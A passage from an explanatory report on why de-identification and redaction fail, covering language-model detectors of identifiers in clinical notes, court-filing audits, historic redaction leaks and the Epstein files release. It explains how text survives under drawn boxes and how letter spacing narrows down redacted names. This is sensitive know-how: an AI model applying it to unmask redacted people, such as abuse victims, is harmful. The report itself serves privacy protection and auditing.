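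When the researchers marked those 22 terms wherever they occurred in the ten notes, the gold standard grew from 1,531 items to 1,758, so the annotators had found at most 87% of the identifiers in these notes. That figure is not typical, because the researchers had picked the notes with the most disagreement. An incomplete gold standard can also make a detector's recall look too high. With the basic instructions, Sonnet 4.6 had a recall of 97.2% on the ten notes under the original gold standard but 84.7% under the corrected one. With the four extra categories, its recall under the corrected gold standard was 98.0%.

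The Texas results also allow a check of the leak calculation. DeepSeek V3.2 found 98.3% of identifiers with the basic instructions, and the notes averaged 53 identifiers each. If misses were independent and every note had the same number of identifiers, about 60% of notes would leak at least one. About 40% did. The notes varied greatly in length, and misses clustered in those with many local terms. No model left more than 65% of notes completely clean, and the true share was probably lower because this count used the original answer key. DeepSeek's high recall also came with 2,264 unnecessary deletions.

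### How far better instructions can go

Palacios and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is specification, because the models can recognise local identifiers but have not been told to look for them. As further evidence, they report that none of 14 more elaborate arrangements, which included having a second model audit the first one's work and having several models vote, achieved a better F1 than a single model with the improved instructions. Voting among three different models did raise recall slightly, from 98.1% to 98.6%.

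Independent evidence also suggests that a second look adds little. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, asked a language model to check its own findings in a set of nursing notes. The model rejected so many real identifiers that recall fell by about 25 points, while precision rose by only three. But this result does not show that better instructions would fix the remaining misses, because a model may fail to recognise the same identifier on both passes.

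How strongly the Texas numbers support the claim depends on the answer key. Under the original key, local identifiers made up 61 of Sonnet 4.6's 211 misses, or 29%. Most of the rest were ordinary identifiers that the basic instructions already covered. In the ten notes selected for a corrected key, recall of 84.7% means about 269 misses, compared with about 43 under the original key, so the newly marked local terms made up roughly 84% of the misses. The share across all 100 notes probably lies between 29% and 84%, because the original key left out many local terms and the ten notes contained unusually many of them.

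The annotators' omissions complicate the claim, because their training covered local identifiers as well as Safe Harbor's categories, yet they still overlooked operating-room codes and the hospital's own initials. A general instruction to mark local identifiers does not help much if an annotator does not know that "GIPS" is an operating-room location. Someone has to supply the actual terms and notice when any are missing. In this study, the models' supposed false alarms drew attention to the missing terms.

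Running detectors on new notes is a stronger test of whether incomplete instructions explain most failures. If they did, a detector should find personal names equally well everywhere, because hospitals define names in nearly the same way. Yet when Heider and Meystre ran six ready-made detectors on four collections of notes without retraining them, average recall for names ranged from 48.8% for deid to 95.9% for CliniDeID. One reason for deid's low score is that it covered only part of some names. The collections came from two hospital systems, and deid's results varied especially widely between them.

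Burkin cites an even larger failure, in which a model trained on i2b2 records found only 39% of the names in a set of intensive-care nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. The comparison somewhat favours the dictionary tools, because deid's developers built it on those notes and gave it lists of local staff and places. Another model trained on i2b2 records found 87% of all identifiers in the half of the notes that Burkin used for development. Differences in what counted as an identifier are unlikely to explain the 39%, because names counted in both datasets.

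Uzuner and colleagues had predicted this kind of failure in 2007. Nearly all the patients in their records appeared with a title, as in "Mr. Smith" or "Ms. Jane Doe", and never just as "Bill". A program could do well on these records by learning that a name follows "Mr." or "Ms.", then miss names in a hospital where staff write more casually. Their demonstration program did well on their test records but sometimes failed badly on examples that volunteers typed in.

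Burkin's tests show how much such clues matter. A detector from Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania found about 96% of identifiers in the nursing notes but only about 74% in a set of discharge summaries. Almost all of the difference came from names that Burkin had generated to fill gaps where the surrounding text didn't make clear what had been there. The detector found 41% of these names and more than 99% of the other identifiers. A language model combined with other detectors found 87% to 89% of the same names. The gap might be smaller on real notes, where names fit their surroundings better, but all the detectors were looking for the same identifiers.

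The sight-unseen track of 2016 supports the same conclusion. The 2014 and 2016 competitions used the same seven main categories, and the records came from the same hospital network. Moving from diabetes to psychiatry still lowered the best score to 0.799, and training on psychiatric notes raised it to 0.914. Differences in the instructions could not have caused much of the drop, because the definition of an identifier had hardly changed.

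The main cause of missed identifiers therefore depends on the detector. For a strong language model, overlooked local terms can cause a large share of the errors, and listing those terms in the instructions is easy. A detector trained on one collection of notes can miss even ordinary names in other collections, and it must then be retrained on new data or replaced. Both fixes require work at each hospital. An instruction to remove "TCH" is useful at Texas Children's in Houston, but other hospitals have their own initials and buildings, and Palacios and colleagues have not tested their instructions elsewhere.

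Results can vary between departments even within that hospital. On 49 notes from children's neurology, annotated by another group and containing mostly standard identifiers, TiDE's recall was 97.6%, about 22 points higher than on the cancer notes. Testing TiDE only in neurology would have given little warning of how much it would miss in oncology. Most published scores come from a similarly favourable setting. *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes* reports that most earlier studies trained and tested their detectors on notes from a single institution.

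## How have blacked-out court and intelligence documents leaked?

In the US federal courts, whoever files a document has to redact it, and the public can read most filings online. Two audits, fifteen years apart, show how often these redactions fail. Intelligence documents have had no comparable audit, so we know about their leaks only from individual cases that somebody happened to notice.

### Two audits of court filings

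After a December 2022 meeting, the judiciary's committee on court administration asked the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research arm, how often public filings contain details that court rules tell filers to redact. The Center's *Unredacted Personally Identifiable Information in Federal Court PACER Documents* (2026) reports 22,391 exposed Social Security numbers and individual taxpayer numbers in a search of nearly 4.7 million filings. The numbers belonged to about 8,300 people and appeared in 4,524 documents, or roughly one filing in a thousand, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judiciary Moves to Bolster Privacy Protections in Federal Court Filings*.

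About a third of the 22,391 numbers were still readable after a failed attempt at redaction. The other 15,000 or so had not been covered at all. A single case supplied 6,198 of the numbers, enough to distort any percentage. Without that case, the share exposed by failed redaction could be between 8% and 46%, depending on whether its filers had tried to redact the numbers. Either way, more than half of the remaining numbers had never been covered. Some of these exposures may have been lawful, since the rules exempt certain records and people waive the protection when they file their own numbers openly.

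Social Security numbers suit an audit of this size because they have a fixed form of nine digits, usually in groups of three, two and four. A program can search millions of documents for that pattern without interpreting the text, though it will flag some harmless numbers and miss some Social Security numbers that were badly scanned.

The committee also wanted to know about children's names, which follow no pattern that a program can search for. Nobody can tell from the name "Tom Hale" whether he is 12 or 52. His age may appear ten pages later, or the only sign that he is a child may be a mention of his school. Finding minors' names therefore took human readers, who are far slower than a pattern search. Birth dates fall in between, because a program can find every date in a filing but needs the surrounding words to tell a birth date from a delivery deadline.

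The earlier benchmark comes from Freedom to Tinker's *Studying the Frequency of Redaction Failures in PACER* (2011), in which Timothy Lee examined how often people had tried to hide something in court documents and failed for technical reasons. This was a narrower kind of failure than the one the open-records campaigner Carl Malamud had documented three years before, when he found more than 1,600 cases in which litigants filed documents with unredacted Social Security numbers. Lee's software searched 1.8 million documents and found about 2,000 with black rectangles of the kind people draw over text. It picked out a few hundred that seemed to have text underneath, and Lee checked those by hand. The redaction had failed in 194 documents, about one in ten of those with rectangles.

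Lee warned that the collection was not a random sample of PACER, which then reportedly held about 500 million documents. If the same rate applied throughout, PACER would have contained about 54,000 failures. Lee more cautiously estimated thousands, and probably tens of thousands. The software also couldn't detect failures in scanned pages without a text layer, so the 194 failures found are a minimum even for the collection.

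About 130 of the 194 documents seemed to come from commercial lawsuits in which companies had tried to hide sales figures and other trade secrets. Others exposed medical information, addresses, birth dates, and the names of witnesses, jurors and one child. Redactions in general hide a very different mix of information. In a second post, Princeton CITP's *What Gets Redacted in Pacer?* (2011), Lee sorted 6,208 redacted documents by what they hid. Of these, 4,315 hid Social Security numbers and only 419 hid trade secrets.

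The method of redaction probably explains much of the difference. Around two-thirds of all the redactions Lee found replaced the sensitive characters with typed Xs, and typing over a number deletes it. Xs are a natural choice for hiding part of a Social Security number, but a company hiding a table of sales figures is more likely to draw a box.

### What a black box leaves in the file

As Lee explains, a PDF usually holds a list of drawing commands, such as one that places a line of text and another that places a rectangle. Drawing a rectangle over a name adds a command to the list and leaves the text command where it was. People draw these boxes because they think of a page as a picture. Some file formats do store a page that way, recording a colour for every point, and turning the points black destroys whatever they showed.

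Software sold for redaction should delete the text as well as cover it. In *Story Beyond the Eye* (2023), Bland, Iyer and Levchenko tested eleven PDF redaction tools that an ordinary user would find through a web search. Two drew a black box over the text but left all of it underneath. Their developers have since fixed them.

Bland and colleagues also searched about ten million court documents in RECAP, a public archive of material from PACER, and found 6,541 names under boxes in 710 documents. In all, about 140,000 words were hidden this way, including entire paragraphs. That is about one document in 14,000, compared with one in 9,300 in Lee's collection. The lower rate is weak evidence of improvement, because neither collection was a random sample and the two programs recognised redactions differently. The researchers gave the courts a list of the documents, and the courts notified the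 people affected.

### What the spacing of letters gives away

The other nine tools did remove the text, but the finished page still held information about it. In most fonts an "m" is wider than an "l", so the width of a gap limits what could have filled it. If someone deletes "Hale" from a line in Times New Roman, "Dale" would fit the gap exactly, because D and H have the same width. "Hall" would be too narrow and "Hayes" too wide.

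Many PDFs reveal more than the width of the redacted text. When Microsoft Word saves a document as a PDF, it shifts some letters by distances too small to see, to correct slight mismatches between its own layout and the font in the file. These shifts build up from left to right along a line, so the position of a letter after a redaction can depend on the redacted letters. Redacting the PDF usually leaves those positions unchanged.

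Bland and colleagues measured the loss in bits. One bit is enough to halve a list of equally likely candidates. If a list has *N* names and the page reveals *I* bits, the uncertainty that remains is like that of a shortlist of this size:

$$\text{shortlist} \approx \frac{N}{2^{I}}$$

They used a list of 151,671 American surnames and simulated redactions in passages from old *New York Times* articles. In Courier, a font whose characters all have the same width, the gap shows only how many letters are missing. That is worth 2.9 bits and leaves the equivalent of about 20,000 surnames. Other fonts reveal much more:

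| Font and source of the PDF | Bits revealed | Equivalent shortlist | Correct guesses if all surnames are equally likely | Correct guesses using how common each surname is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman, no small adjustments | 8.2 | 520 | under 1% | 28% |
| Times New Roman, Word 2007–2016 | 12.4 | 28 | 11% | 59% |
| Calibri, Word 2007–2016 | 14.8 | 5 | 33% | 81% |

The last column is higher because a few surnames are very common, so someone who always picks the most common name on the shortlist will often be right. The weakness affects names and other short pieces of text. Spacing reveals almost nothing about a Social Security number beyond its length, because digits nearly always share one width. In a sample of 100 real redactions, 52 hid personal names, 26 hid phrases too long to attack, and 17 hid numbers.

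Redacted names in real documents were harder to recover than those in the simulations, where the attacker always had the right name on the list and knew how the program had laid out the page. The researchers found 711 suitable redacted names in documents released under the Freedom of Information Act and tested them against about 15 billion combinations of first name and surname. For 382 of the redactions, nothing on the list fitted. The median result was 494 possible names, and only three redactions had a single match. In two court documents where the true name was already known, the method produced shortlists of 24 and 210 people. Both included the right person, but that person's name was not the most common on either list.

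The researchers' opening claim that they "effectively deredact hundreds" of real documents is therefore too strong for the names they tested. Their later description of the method as ruling names out is more accurate. Ruling names out can still expose someone. A journalist or a gang that already suspects one of thirty people needs only a few bits of information to identify the right one, and testing against a national list of names doesn't measure that danger. Nine redactions in a collection of national security documents hid nationalities rather than people. With only 509 candidate words, the method reduced five of the nine to a single answer.

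Charts have the same weakness. Paul Dietrich, who contributes to the transparency website Cryptome, used a chart with blacked-out figures to work out how many communications the US National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted in Italy. The bar was still visible, so he measured its height. The Associated Press' *Media sometimes try, fail to keep NSA's secrets* (2014) reports that his answer was correct.

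The safest remedy, which the NSA advises, is to replace the secret words with filler in the original document before making the PDF, so that the spacing depends on the filler. Courts and agencies can't always do this, because they may not have the original or may have to preserve its layout. The next best choice is to turn the page into a picture. In an experiment with ten names, this reduced the information revealed by the width from about 11 bits to about 8, though Bland and colleagues caution that the true loss of privacy may be larger.

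When a page is turned into a picture, people also can no longer search its text or have a screen reader read it aloud, unless someone runs text recognition on the page after redaction. Lee advised against marking up a printout and scanning it for a similar reason. Redacting the whole line around a name would hide the name's width, but it would also remove words that the public is entitled to read. Even changing the spacing of the unredacted words can be a problem where the law requires the rest of the document to stay unchanged.

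### The Calipari report, 2005

On 4 March 2005, US soldiers at a checkpoint in Baghdad shot dead Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer who had just secured the release of a kidnapped journalist. The US command in Iraq investigated and posted a heavily redacted report online. The redactions were meant to hide the number and type of insurgent attacks on the road to Baghdad's airport, how US troops secured checkpoints, and how the soldiers had manned this one. Stars and Stripes (2005) reported that the Pentagon had repeatedly refused to discuss such details.

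The blacked-out text in the US military report remained in the file. According to Kotadia's *US military security defeated by copy & paste*, a representative of Adobe, which developed the PDF format, suggested that someone had placed black rectangles over the text instead of deleting it. An Italian blogger noticed the hidden text shortly after the report was posted, according to Route Fifty's *Acrobat user gaffe exposes classified Defense information* (2005). The command took the report down the same weekend, but other websites had already copied it.

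The reviewers had found the passages they wanted to hide, since the boxes covered the ones that caused the alarm, but the edit failed to conceal them. A spokesman admitted that the procedures were inadequate, though officials could not say how the mistake had happened.

### The airport screening manual, 2009

A US government inquiry reconstructed the next case almost hour by hour. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) wanted private companies to bid for the screening work at seven airports in Montana, and bidders needed to see its screening manual. The agency had previously made companies sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing it. Its lawyers and privacy staff objected to how it collected the signatories' personal details, so it decided to publish a redacted manual instead.

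The redactions were meant to remove "sensitive security information", a legal category with 16 types. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *TSA's Breach of Sensitive Security Information* (2010) explains that three reviewers normally check a document in turn. This request was urgent, so a small group met at 1:00 on 7 July 2008 and agreed on the redactions. One of them then created the files and sent them at 3:03.

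The boxes in the published version covered the text without removing it. The office had instructed staff to create two redacted files that looked identical and had the same name, although only one was secure. The procedure included a text search that should have exposed the error, but did not require a second person to check the result.

Colleagues then came close to finding the mistake twice, but both times they noticed only the "sensitive" labels still visible at the top and bottom of the manual's pages, not the text under the boxes. In August 2008, someone returned the manual because of the labels. In March 2009, after the manual had gone online, the labels caused concern again. The office blacked them out and sent back a new version, in which the text under the other boxes was still readable.

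The manual stayed online from 3 March until 6 December 2009, more than three months after the agency awarded the contract. According to CRN's *TSA Breach Exposes Passenger Screening Manual*, it described how screeners check bags for explosives and whom they should screen, and it included pictures of the identity cards of members of Congress and CIA officers. The agency replied that it had never implemented this version and had since revised the manual six times, according to Security Magazine.

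That reply fits poorly with the inquiry's own evidence. The manual's official implementation date was 30 June 2008. In February 2009, before posting it, staff compared it with the version then in use and judged the differences insignificant. Later revisions may have changed more, but for at least part of those nine months the public copy was probably close to current practice.

The inspector general blamed the edit and the missing checks, not the choice of what to hide. The main fix was to have someone other than the redactor search each finished file for the words that should have been removed. This search would catch text left under a box, but not a sensitive passage overlooked at the July meeting, because nobody would know to search for it.

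### Newspapers and broadcasters, 2013–2014

Journalists also had to redact the NSA documents they published from Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor. In January 2014, *The New York Times* posted slides about spying through smartphone apps, with three redactions covering an employee's name and the description of a network the agency had targeted. According to Vice's *Blame the Press, Not Snowden, for Redaction Blunders in NSA Documents*, readers could recover the text under all three, and Cryptome seems to have spotted this first. The name was circulating within minutes. The newspaper replaced the file and blamed a production error, so this was another failed edit.

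The Associated Press counted at least eight accidental disclosures in published NSA documents, which together named at least six intelligence workers. The disclosures had different causes. The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation blurred its documents too lightly before filming them, so a viewer who paused the programme could read three employees' names. The Brazilian station Globo showed two more names for less than a second. Its news director said the station hadn't known they belonged to NSA employees. If Globo meant to withhold employees' names, it failed to recognise these two, and better blurring would not have fixed that.

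*The Guardian* made a different kind of mistake when it published a document that appeared to identify a man living abroad as a target of American intelligence. A software engineer in California read it and tried to reach the man at his office to warn him. *The Guardian* had shown the document to US officials before publication, and they had not advised against it. The newspaper later decided to redact the slide. The people who checked the page hadn't realised what a reader could learn from it, so the mistake was in choosing what to redact rather than in carrying out the redaction.

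### The Manafort filing, 2019

In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, the former chairman of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, filed a reply to prosecutors' accusation that he had lied to them after agreeing to cooperate. The lawyers had blacked out several passages, but reporters soon found that they could read them. The case was closely watched, and guidance on safe redaction had been available for years.

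The passages showed what the alleged lies were about. Prosecutors believed, among other things, that Manafort had shared campaign polling data with Konstantin Kilimnik, a business associate whom they had linked to Russian intelligence. The lawyers had covered the right passages, but the document they filed still contained the words. They soon replaced it with a corrected version, but anyone who had read the first already knew what the passages said.

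### Why failed boxes dominate the known cases

Five of these seven leaks were editing failures: the Calipari report, the screening manual, the *Times* slides, the Canadian broadcast and the Manafort filing. Globo apparently missed an item, and *The Guardian* misjudged what to withhold. These cases don't show that most redactions fail at the editing stage.

A failed redaction box is unusually easy to recognise, because the black rectangle shows that somebody wanted to hide the words and the words are still there underneath. An overlooked name looks like any other name, so a reader who doesn't know that it should be secret has no reason to report it. A badly chosen target is even harder to spot, because the redactions match the instructions exactly. The engineer who read *The Guardian*'s slide had to work out what it implied before having anything to report.

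The Federal Judicial Center's count supports this explanation. Its researchers looked for exposed numbers whether or not anyone had tried to hide them, and nobody had tried to redact most of the numbers they found. Lee's figures can't settle the question, because Lee's software looked only for documents that somebody had tried to redact. Overlooked items could make up a much smaller share of leaks from intelligence documents than from court filings, because specialists usually review intelligence documents, while some people who file in court may not know the rule at all.

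The number of known cases also depends heavily on who is looking. Dietrich, a reader in Oregon, pointed out nearly all of the errors in the Associated Press review, which might otherwise have found only two or three. A blogger found the Calipari text within days, but the screening manual was public for nine months before anyone alerted the agency. Some of the 710 court documents may have sat in the archive for years until a program searched it. People who want to use a secret have no reason to announce that they have found it, and Dietrich assumed that any competent foreign intelligence service had already read the same names.

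The cases also don't show how often redaction works. Thousands of redactions may have held for each one that failed, and only Lee's count, which found 194 failures among about 2,000 documents, gives even a rough rate. Audits check documents against the existing list of what must be redacted, so they miss anything the list omits. For example, a search for violations would miss a company's employer identification number, because the court rule does not yet cover it.

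## What went wrong when the target was a list of names?

On 30 January 2026, the US Department of Justice published more than three million pages about Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who abused girls for years. The department had compiled a list of victims' names to remove, and more than 500 lawyers and other staff had reviewed the files, but within two days reporters found dozens of victims' names in the published pages. The department also published its instructions to reviewers, so outsiders can check many of the errors against them.

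### What Congress let the department withhold

The Epstein Files Transparency Act became law on 19 November 2025. It gave the attorney general 30 days to publish the Justice Department's unclassified records on Epstein and his associate Ghislaine Maxwell, whom a jury convicted of sex trafficking in 2021. Judge Engelmayer's *Opinion & Order* (2025) lists the five kinds of material that the Act allows the department to withhold or redact: victims' personal details and private files; child sexual abuse material; anything that would endanger an active investigation or prosecution; images of death, physical abuse or injury; and properly classified information.

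The Act also bars the department from redacting anything because it is embarrassing, politically sensitive or harmful to someone's reputation, and requires it to publish a written justification for every redaction.

The Act permits but does not require the department to redact victims' details. For records from Maxwell's case, Engelmayer also ordered the US attorney in Manhattan to certify that staff had reviewed them to protect victims' privacy.

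The judges had reason to be cautious. A group of victims complained that the department had left their names in documents it gave to a congressional committee, which then published them. The department answered that those names were already public, but promised to redact such names in future. Judge Richard Berman, who had overseen Epstein's case, demanded a detailed description of the department's privacy process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Epstein Judge Moves to Shield Victim Privacy After Names Exposed* (2025). A victim's relative also asked to have their own name removed because it would help readers identify the victim, and a list containing only victims would not have included that name.

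### The list and the open categories

The department described its method to both judges in its *Letter on Maxwell and Epstein file redactions* (2025), filed on 19 December as Document 93 in *United States v. Epstein*, 19 Cr. 490. After more than 30 meetings and calls with victims and their lawyers, it had compiled a "Victim Privacy File" of names and other identifying details. Prosecutors in Manhattan checked that the redactions covered everything in this file and four broader categories:

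- context suggesting that a person in a document is a victim
- women's faces
- the faces and names of apparent minors
- details that identify a victim through her family, close associates or "unique characteristics"

When in doubt, they had to set the document aside for further review. This target was much wider than a list of names. In the Ruth Hale example, it would have covered "mayor of Arden" as a unique characteristic.

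The department also told the judges how the process could fail. Software and reviewers could make mistakes, and the department might know too little about a victim to recognise her details. Readers might also "piece together" fragments that were harmless separately. Intelligence agencies use this mosaic argument to justify withholding documents, but the department made it about documents it was about to publish.

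On the same day, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) told Congress that it had collected more than 1,200 names of victims and their relatives. The department's review software highlighted these names, but its *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026), dated 4 January, warned that the software could miss misspellings and mark people who weren't victims. Highlighting did not work in images or Excel files. The list also omitted a few very common first names that witnesses had used as pseudonyms at Maxwell's trial, so reviewers had to judge from context whether such a name referred to a witness.

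Reviewers also had to look for clues such as a victim's former school, past jobs and friends, which are hard to spot without knowing about the victim's life. A school's name looks harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know the victim studied there, just as "GIPS" looked harmless to annotators who didn't know it was an operating-room location. So the open categories still depended on what the department knew about each person.

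FBI staff had struggled to decide what to redact before Congress acted. In March 2025, employees processing Epstein records asked for "clear and specific guidance" on photographs and on which names to hide, according to AlterNet's *FOIA analysis reveals 'chaotic' and 'frenzied' Epstein files review process*.

### How many names got through

On 1 February 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* searched for the full names of 47 victims and found 43 of them unredacted, according to its report as republished by To Vima. More than two dozen of the 43 were minors when they were abused. The names appeared in the department's keyword search, several of them more than 100 times.

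Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the errors affected ".001%" of the material, which literally means about 35 of the nearly 3.5 million pages released by then. *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* (Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo, 2026) reports that the department had withdrawn several thousand documents and media files by the following day, which is hard to reconcile with 35 pages. Blanche may have meant one page in a thousand, or about 3,500 pages.

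As with the hospital records, even a low miss rate can expose most of the people. With 99% recall and independent misses, a name mentioned 240 times has about a 91% chance (1 − 0.99²⁴⁰) of being left visible at least once. The *Journal* also found 91% of its 47 names, although those people may not have been typical of everyone on the department's list.

However, random slips cannot explain all the exposures. At 99% recall, a name would need about 10,000 mentions for 100 to remain. For the women whose names were left in that often, reviewers more likely missed the same name repeatedly, or whole batches of documents escaped proper review.

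### Missed items

In one 2008 email listing victims whom prosecutors needed to contact, the reviewers hid ten names but left one in the middle of the list visible. Another email listed 32 child victims, and reviewers hid only one of the names, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia, All Oversight Democrats, Demand Answers* (2026). The instructions covered these names, so the reviewers either missed them or found them and didn't hide them.

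Two of the victims' lawyers said they had given the department a list of 350 victims on 4 December, and that a basic keyword search would have exposed the problem. The department told Congress in a letter titled *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026) that Manhattan prosecutors had searched for known victims' names in the records covered by the court's order. Lawyers in southern Florida had also searched their files for sensitive details. But the general second review, by 40 lawyers, covered only a sample of the documents.

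Checking a sample can show that reviewers are making a certain mistake, but it doesn't find every instance. If the lawyers check one document in twenty, they will miss about nineteen in twenty of the faulty ones unless they search the unchecked documents for the same mistake.

On 5 January, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) had told Engelmayer that it was running extra electronic searches "where technology allows". Either those searches did not cover all the files or staff did not correct every match. The public website could find at least some of the exposed names, so the technology was adequate for those. The inspector general who investigated the airport screening manual had recommended the same kind of search.

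Some errors came at the end of a file. In *Epstein files*, the German broadcaster DW (2026) describes a transcript in which reviewers hid a survivor's name until the last page, where a lawyer thanks her by name. The name was still readable in July, six months after the release. Sisak and colleagues describe a set of more than 100 pictures of one woman in which reviewers covered her face in all but the last. In both cases, the reviewers evidently knew what to hide but didn't hide it everywhere.

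A smaller group of errors came from the editing itself. Readers could double-click some redactions to reveal the text underneath, as in the Calipari and Manafort documents.

### What the list left out

On 5 February, the department told the New York judges that victims and their lawyers had identified "new victims and new identifiers", including nicknames, email addresses and family names. Michigan Public's *DOJ admits redaction errors in Epstein docs* (2026) reports that staff were using these in further searches.

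The written instructions already covered victims' email addresses and relatives' names, so a reviewer who left one visible had missed it, even if the searches could not have caught it because it was not on the list. But no search for listed names would have found the newly identified victims. Reviewers could have noticed some of them from context, but the department needed information from the victims themselves to find the others.

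That left much of the correcting to the people the department had exposed. One of the lawyers said some victims had to find and submit more than 100 links to get their names removed. A victim also can't search for documents she doesn't know about. She may recognise an email she wrote, but she has no reason to look for an investigator's memo that mentions her old nickname.

Reviewers also left victims' first names in some documents and their surnames in others. Suppose one email reads "Ruth ▇▇▇▇ will arrive on Friday" and another about the same trip reads "Ms Hale will arrive on Friday." A reviewer who sees only one of these emails might find it acceptable, because many people are called Ruth and many are called Hale, but someone who reads both can recover the full name. If reviewers judged each document separately, the target was wrong, and should have been what a reader could learn from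 the whole collection. The department had foreseen this danger in its December letter, but a reviewer looking at one email could do little about it.

DW found another gap in the target. In one recording, a person who called an official hotline with information about Epstein gives their name, although their phone number is bleeped out. The protocol protected victims, confidential sources and cooperating witnesses, but did not clearly cover members of the public who called with tips.

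### Copies that did not match

The same collection contained a second recording of that call, in which the phone number was audible too. Sisak and colleagues also report several cases where reviewers hid a name in one version of a document and left it visible in another.

The department had expected many duplicates, because its offices had shared files for two decades. The protocol was to mark duplicates without redacting them. This is safe if the reviewers recognise every copy and the department publishes only the redacted one. But an email can appear alone, as an attachment and inside several longer chains, and a different reviewer may see each version. If five reviewers each check one copy, each hides a name 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the name will be hidden in all five copies only 77% of the time.

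The list also changed during the review. The department added names when victims' lawyers supplied them and dropped others when it decided those people no longer needed protection. It stopped redacting the dropped names "on a go-forward basis", without promising to revisit every earlier document. Two reviewers could therefore follow their instructions and still redact two copies of the same document differently. A reader who compares the copies can't tell whether one reviewer overlooked a name or worked from an older list.

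Redacting a name in some copies of a document but not others can reveal more than leaving it visible in all of them. A woman's name in an email does not by itself show that she was a victim, but if a black box covers it in another copy, the reader learns that the department tried to protect her.

Late corrections can have the same effect. DW obtained early copies of the files from a public preservation project and compared them with more than 800,000 files it had downloaded from the department's website by mid-February. It used hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents, to find files that had changed. More than 500,000 early files had disappeared from the website, though not necessarily because of redaction errors. DW also found new redactions in some of the changed files. Anyone with both versions can see what the department later hid.

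### The opposite complaint

Many people also accused the department of hiding too much. Representative Thomas Massie, one of the Act's main sponsors, made both complaints in one interview, quoted in Truthout's *DOJ Under Congressional Scrutiny After Improper Redactions in Epstein Files*. He asked why the department had released victims' names, and then asked "what are these redactions?"

Both complaints can be true, because a review can have poor recall and poor precision at once. Telling reviewers to be more cautious would probably improve recall but worsen precision.

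Some of the disputed redactions followed from the protocol, which went beyond the Act's five categories:

| Detail | Does the Act list a ground for withholding it? | Instruction in the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's name | yes | redact |
| Face of an unidentified woman | only if she is a victim | redact, with exceptions for Maxwell and well-known public figures |
| Name of an ordinary prosecutor on the case | no | redact |
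| Internal advice on whether to charge Epstein | no, and the Act specifically requests such records | redact if legally privileged |
| Epstein's email address | no | keep |

In *OBJECTION*, a former public defender who writes the newsletter objectioneverything argues that the rule on privileged material defeats much of the Act's purpose. Congress demanded the department's discussions about whether to prosecute Epstein, but the protocol let reviewers hide "deliberative" documents, which include such discussions. By January, the department had redacted or withheld about 200,000 pages as privileged.

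The department answered that these privileges come from long-standing common law, and that Congress must say so clearly to override them. The protocol cites the Privacy Act, an older law on government records about individuals, as grounds for hiding employees' names. Under the protocol, reviewers were also not to apply privileges liberally. The disagreement is therefore largely about where the legal boundary lies, and better detection would not settle it.

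The department defended covering women's faces by saying that it could not identify everyone in the photographs, and that a woman it failed to recognise might be a victim. This policy gives up precision to protect people the list may have missed. It also means that a black box over a woman's face no longer shows that she was a victim.

Other excessive redactions broke the department's own rules. The protocol required reviewers to leave Epstein's email addresses visible, but the department admitted in July that it had hidden one, according to objectioneverything. The department had also hidden a businessman's name because it appeared on a page with victims' names, and restored it after Massie objected. Reviewers could have redacted only the victims' names.

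In a lawsuit by the journalist and lawyer Katie Phang, Judge Emmet Sullivan ordered the department on 25 June to release unredacted versions of several files or explain why it could not. The department replied that its redactions were appropriate and that it had already complied with the Act, according to ABC News' *DOJ declines to turn over additional Epstein files, says redactions were appropriate* (2026).

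In July, an anonymous survivor asked Sullivan to keep her name hidden in two of the disputed documents. She had written both while under Epstein's control, and the rest of the text was already public. Her lawyer also asked for 14 days' notice before the department uncovers any victim's name. Without notice, a victim may not learn that the department has lifted a redaction until her name appears in the press, because the redaction hides whose name is under it.

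### Documents nobody reviewed, and the audits

The review software had a tag for documents in foreign languages, which first-level reviewers could not assess. The department left these documents out of the release. In September, Sullivan rejected the department's explanation and ordered it to show that a review was under way. The Dispute Index's *Phang v. Blanche* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused to pause that order on 28 October. The department argues that the Act does not require it to release these documents and that Phang has no right to sue.

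In April 2026, the department's inspector general announced an audit of how the department had identified, redacted and released the records. No findings appear to be public yet. Scripps News' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026) reports that the Republican-led committee criticised the administration's handling of the release on 10 November.

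Phang's lawsuit may produce more evidence. A sworn declaration identified the review software as Everlaw, which offers generative AI tools, but it is unclear whether reviewers used them. Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026) reports that Phang said Sullivan had also ordered the department to produce its administrative record by 1 December. That record could include further instructions to reviewers. If it also shows when each name was added to or removed from the list, it could help distinguish the names that reviewers overlooked from those they had not yet been told to remove.

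## What still identifies a person when every listed identifier is gone?

If reviewers had hidden every victim's name in the Epstein files, a reader might still have recognised a woman from her school, her job and her home town, because very few people share all three. A detector that finds every item on its list still leaves such combinations of quasi-identifiers in the text.

### Counting the people who fit

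The people who match everything left in a document form its *anonymity set*. If 50 people match, a reader who knows nothing else has a one in 50 chance of picking the right one. If only one person matches, the reader has identified her.

Suppose a hospital in a state with 2 million residents releases a note about a woman in her forties who lives in Arden and tunes pianos.

| What the reader takes into account | Residents who still fit |
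|---|---|
| nothing | 2,000,000 |
| a woman in her forties | 100,000 |
| she lives in Arden | 1,000 |
| she tunes pianos | 1 |

Safe Harbor would remove the town, and if piano tuners are equally common everywhere, about 100 women would then fit the note.

A reader without a register of the whole population can estimate the last number by multiplying shares. One resident in 20 is a woman in her forties, one in 100 lives in Arden and one in 1,000 tunes pianos:

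$$2{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 1$$

The multiplication is valid only if the details are independent, meaning one detail doesn't change the odds of another. If Arden has a piano factory, 40 of the 1,000 women might be tuners, and the note would be safer than estimated. If nearly all tuners are men, a woman who tunes pianos would stand out even in a large city.

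Even if the details are independent, an average of one match doesn't guarantee that the patient is unique. If each of the other 999 women has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a tuner, the chance that the patient is the only tuner is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%.

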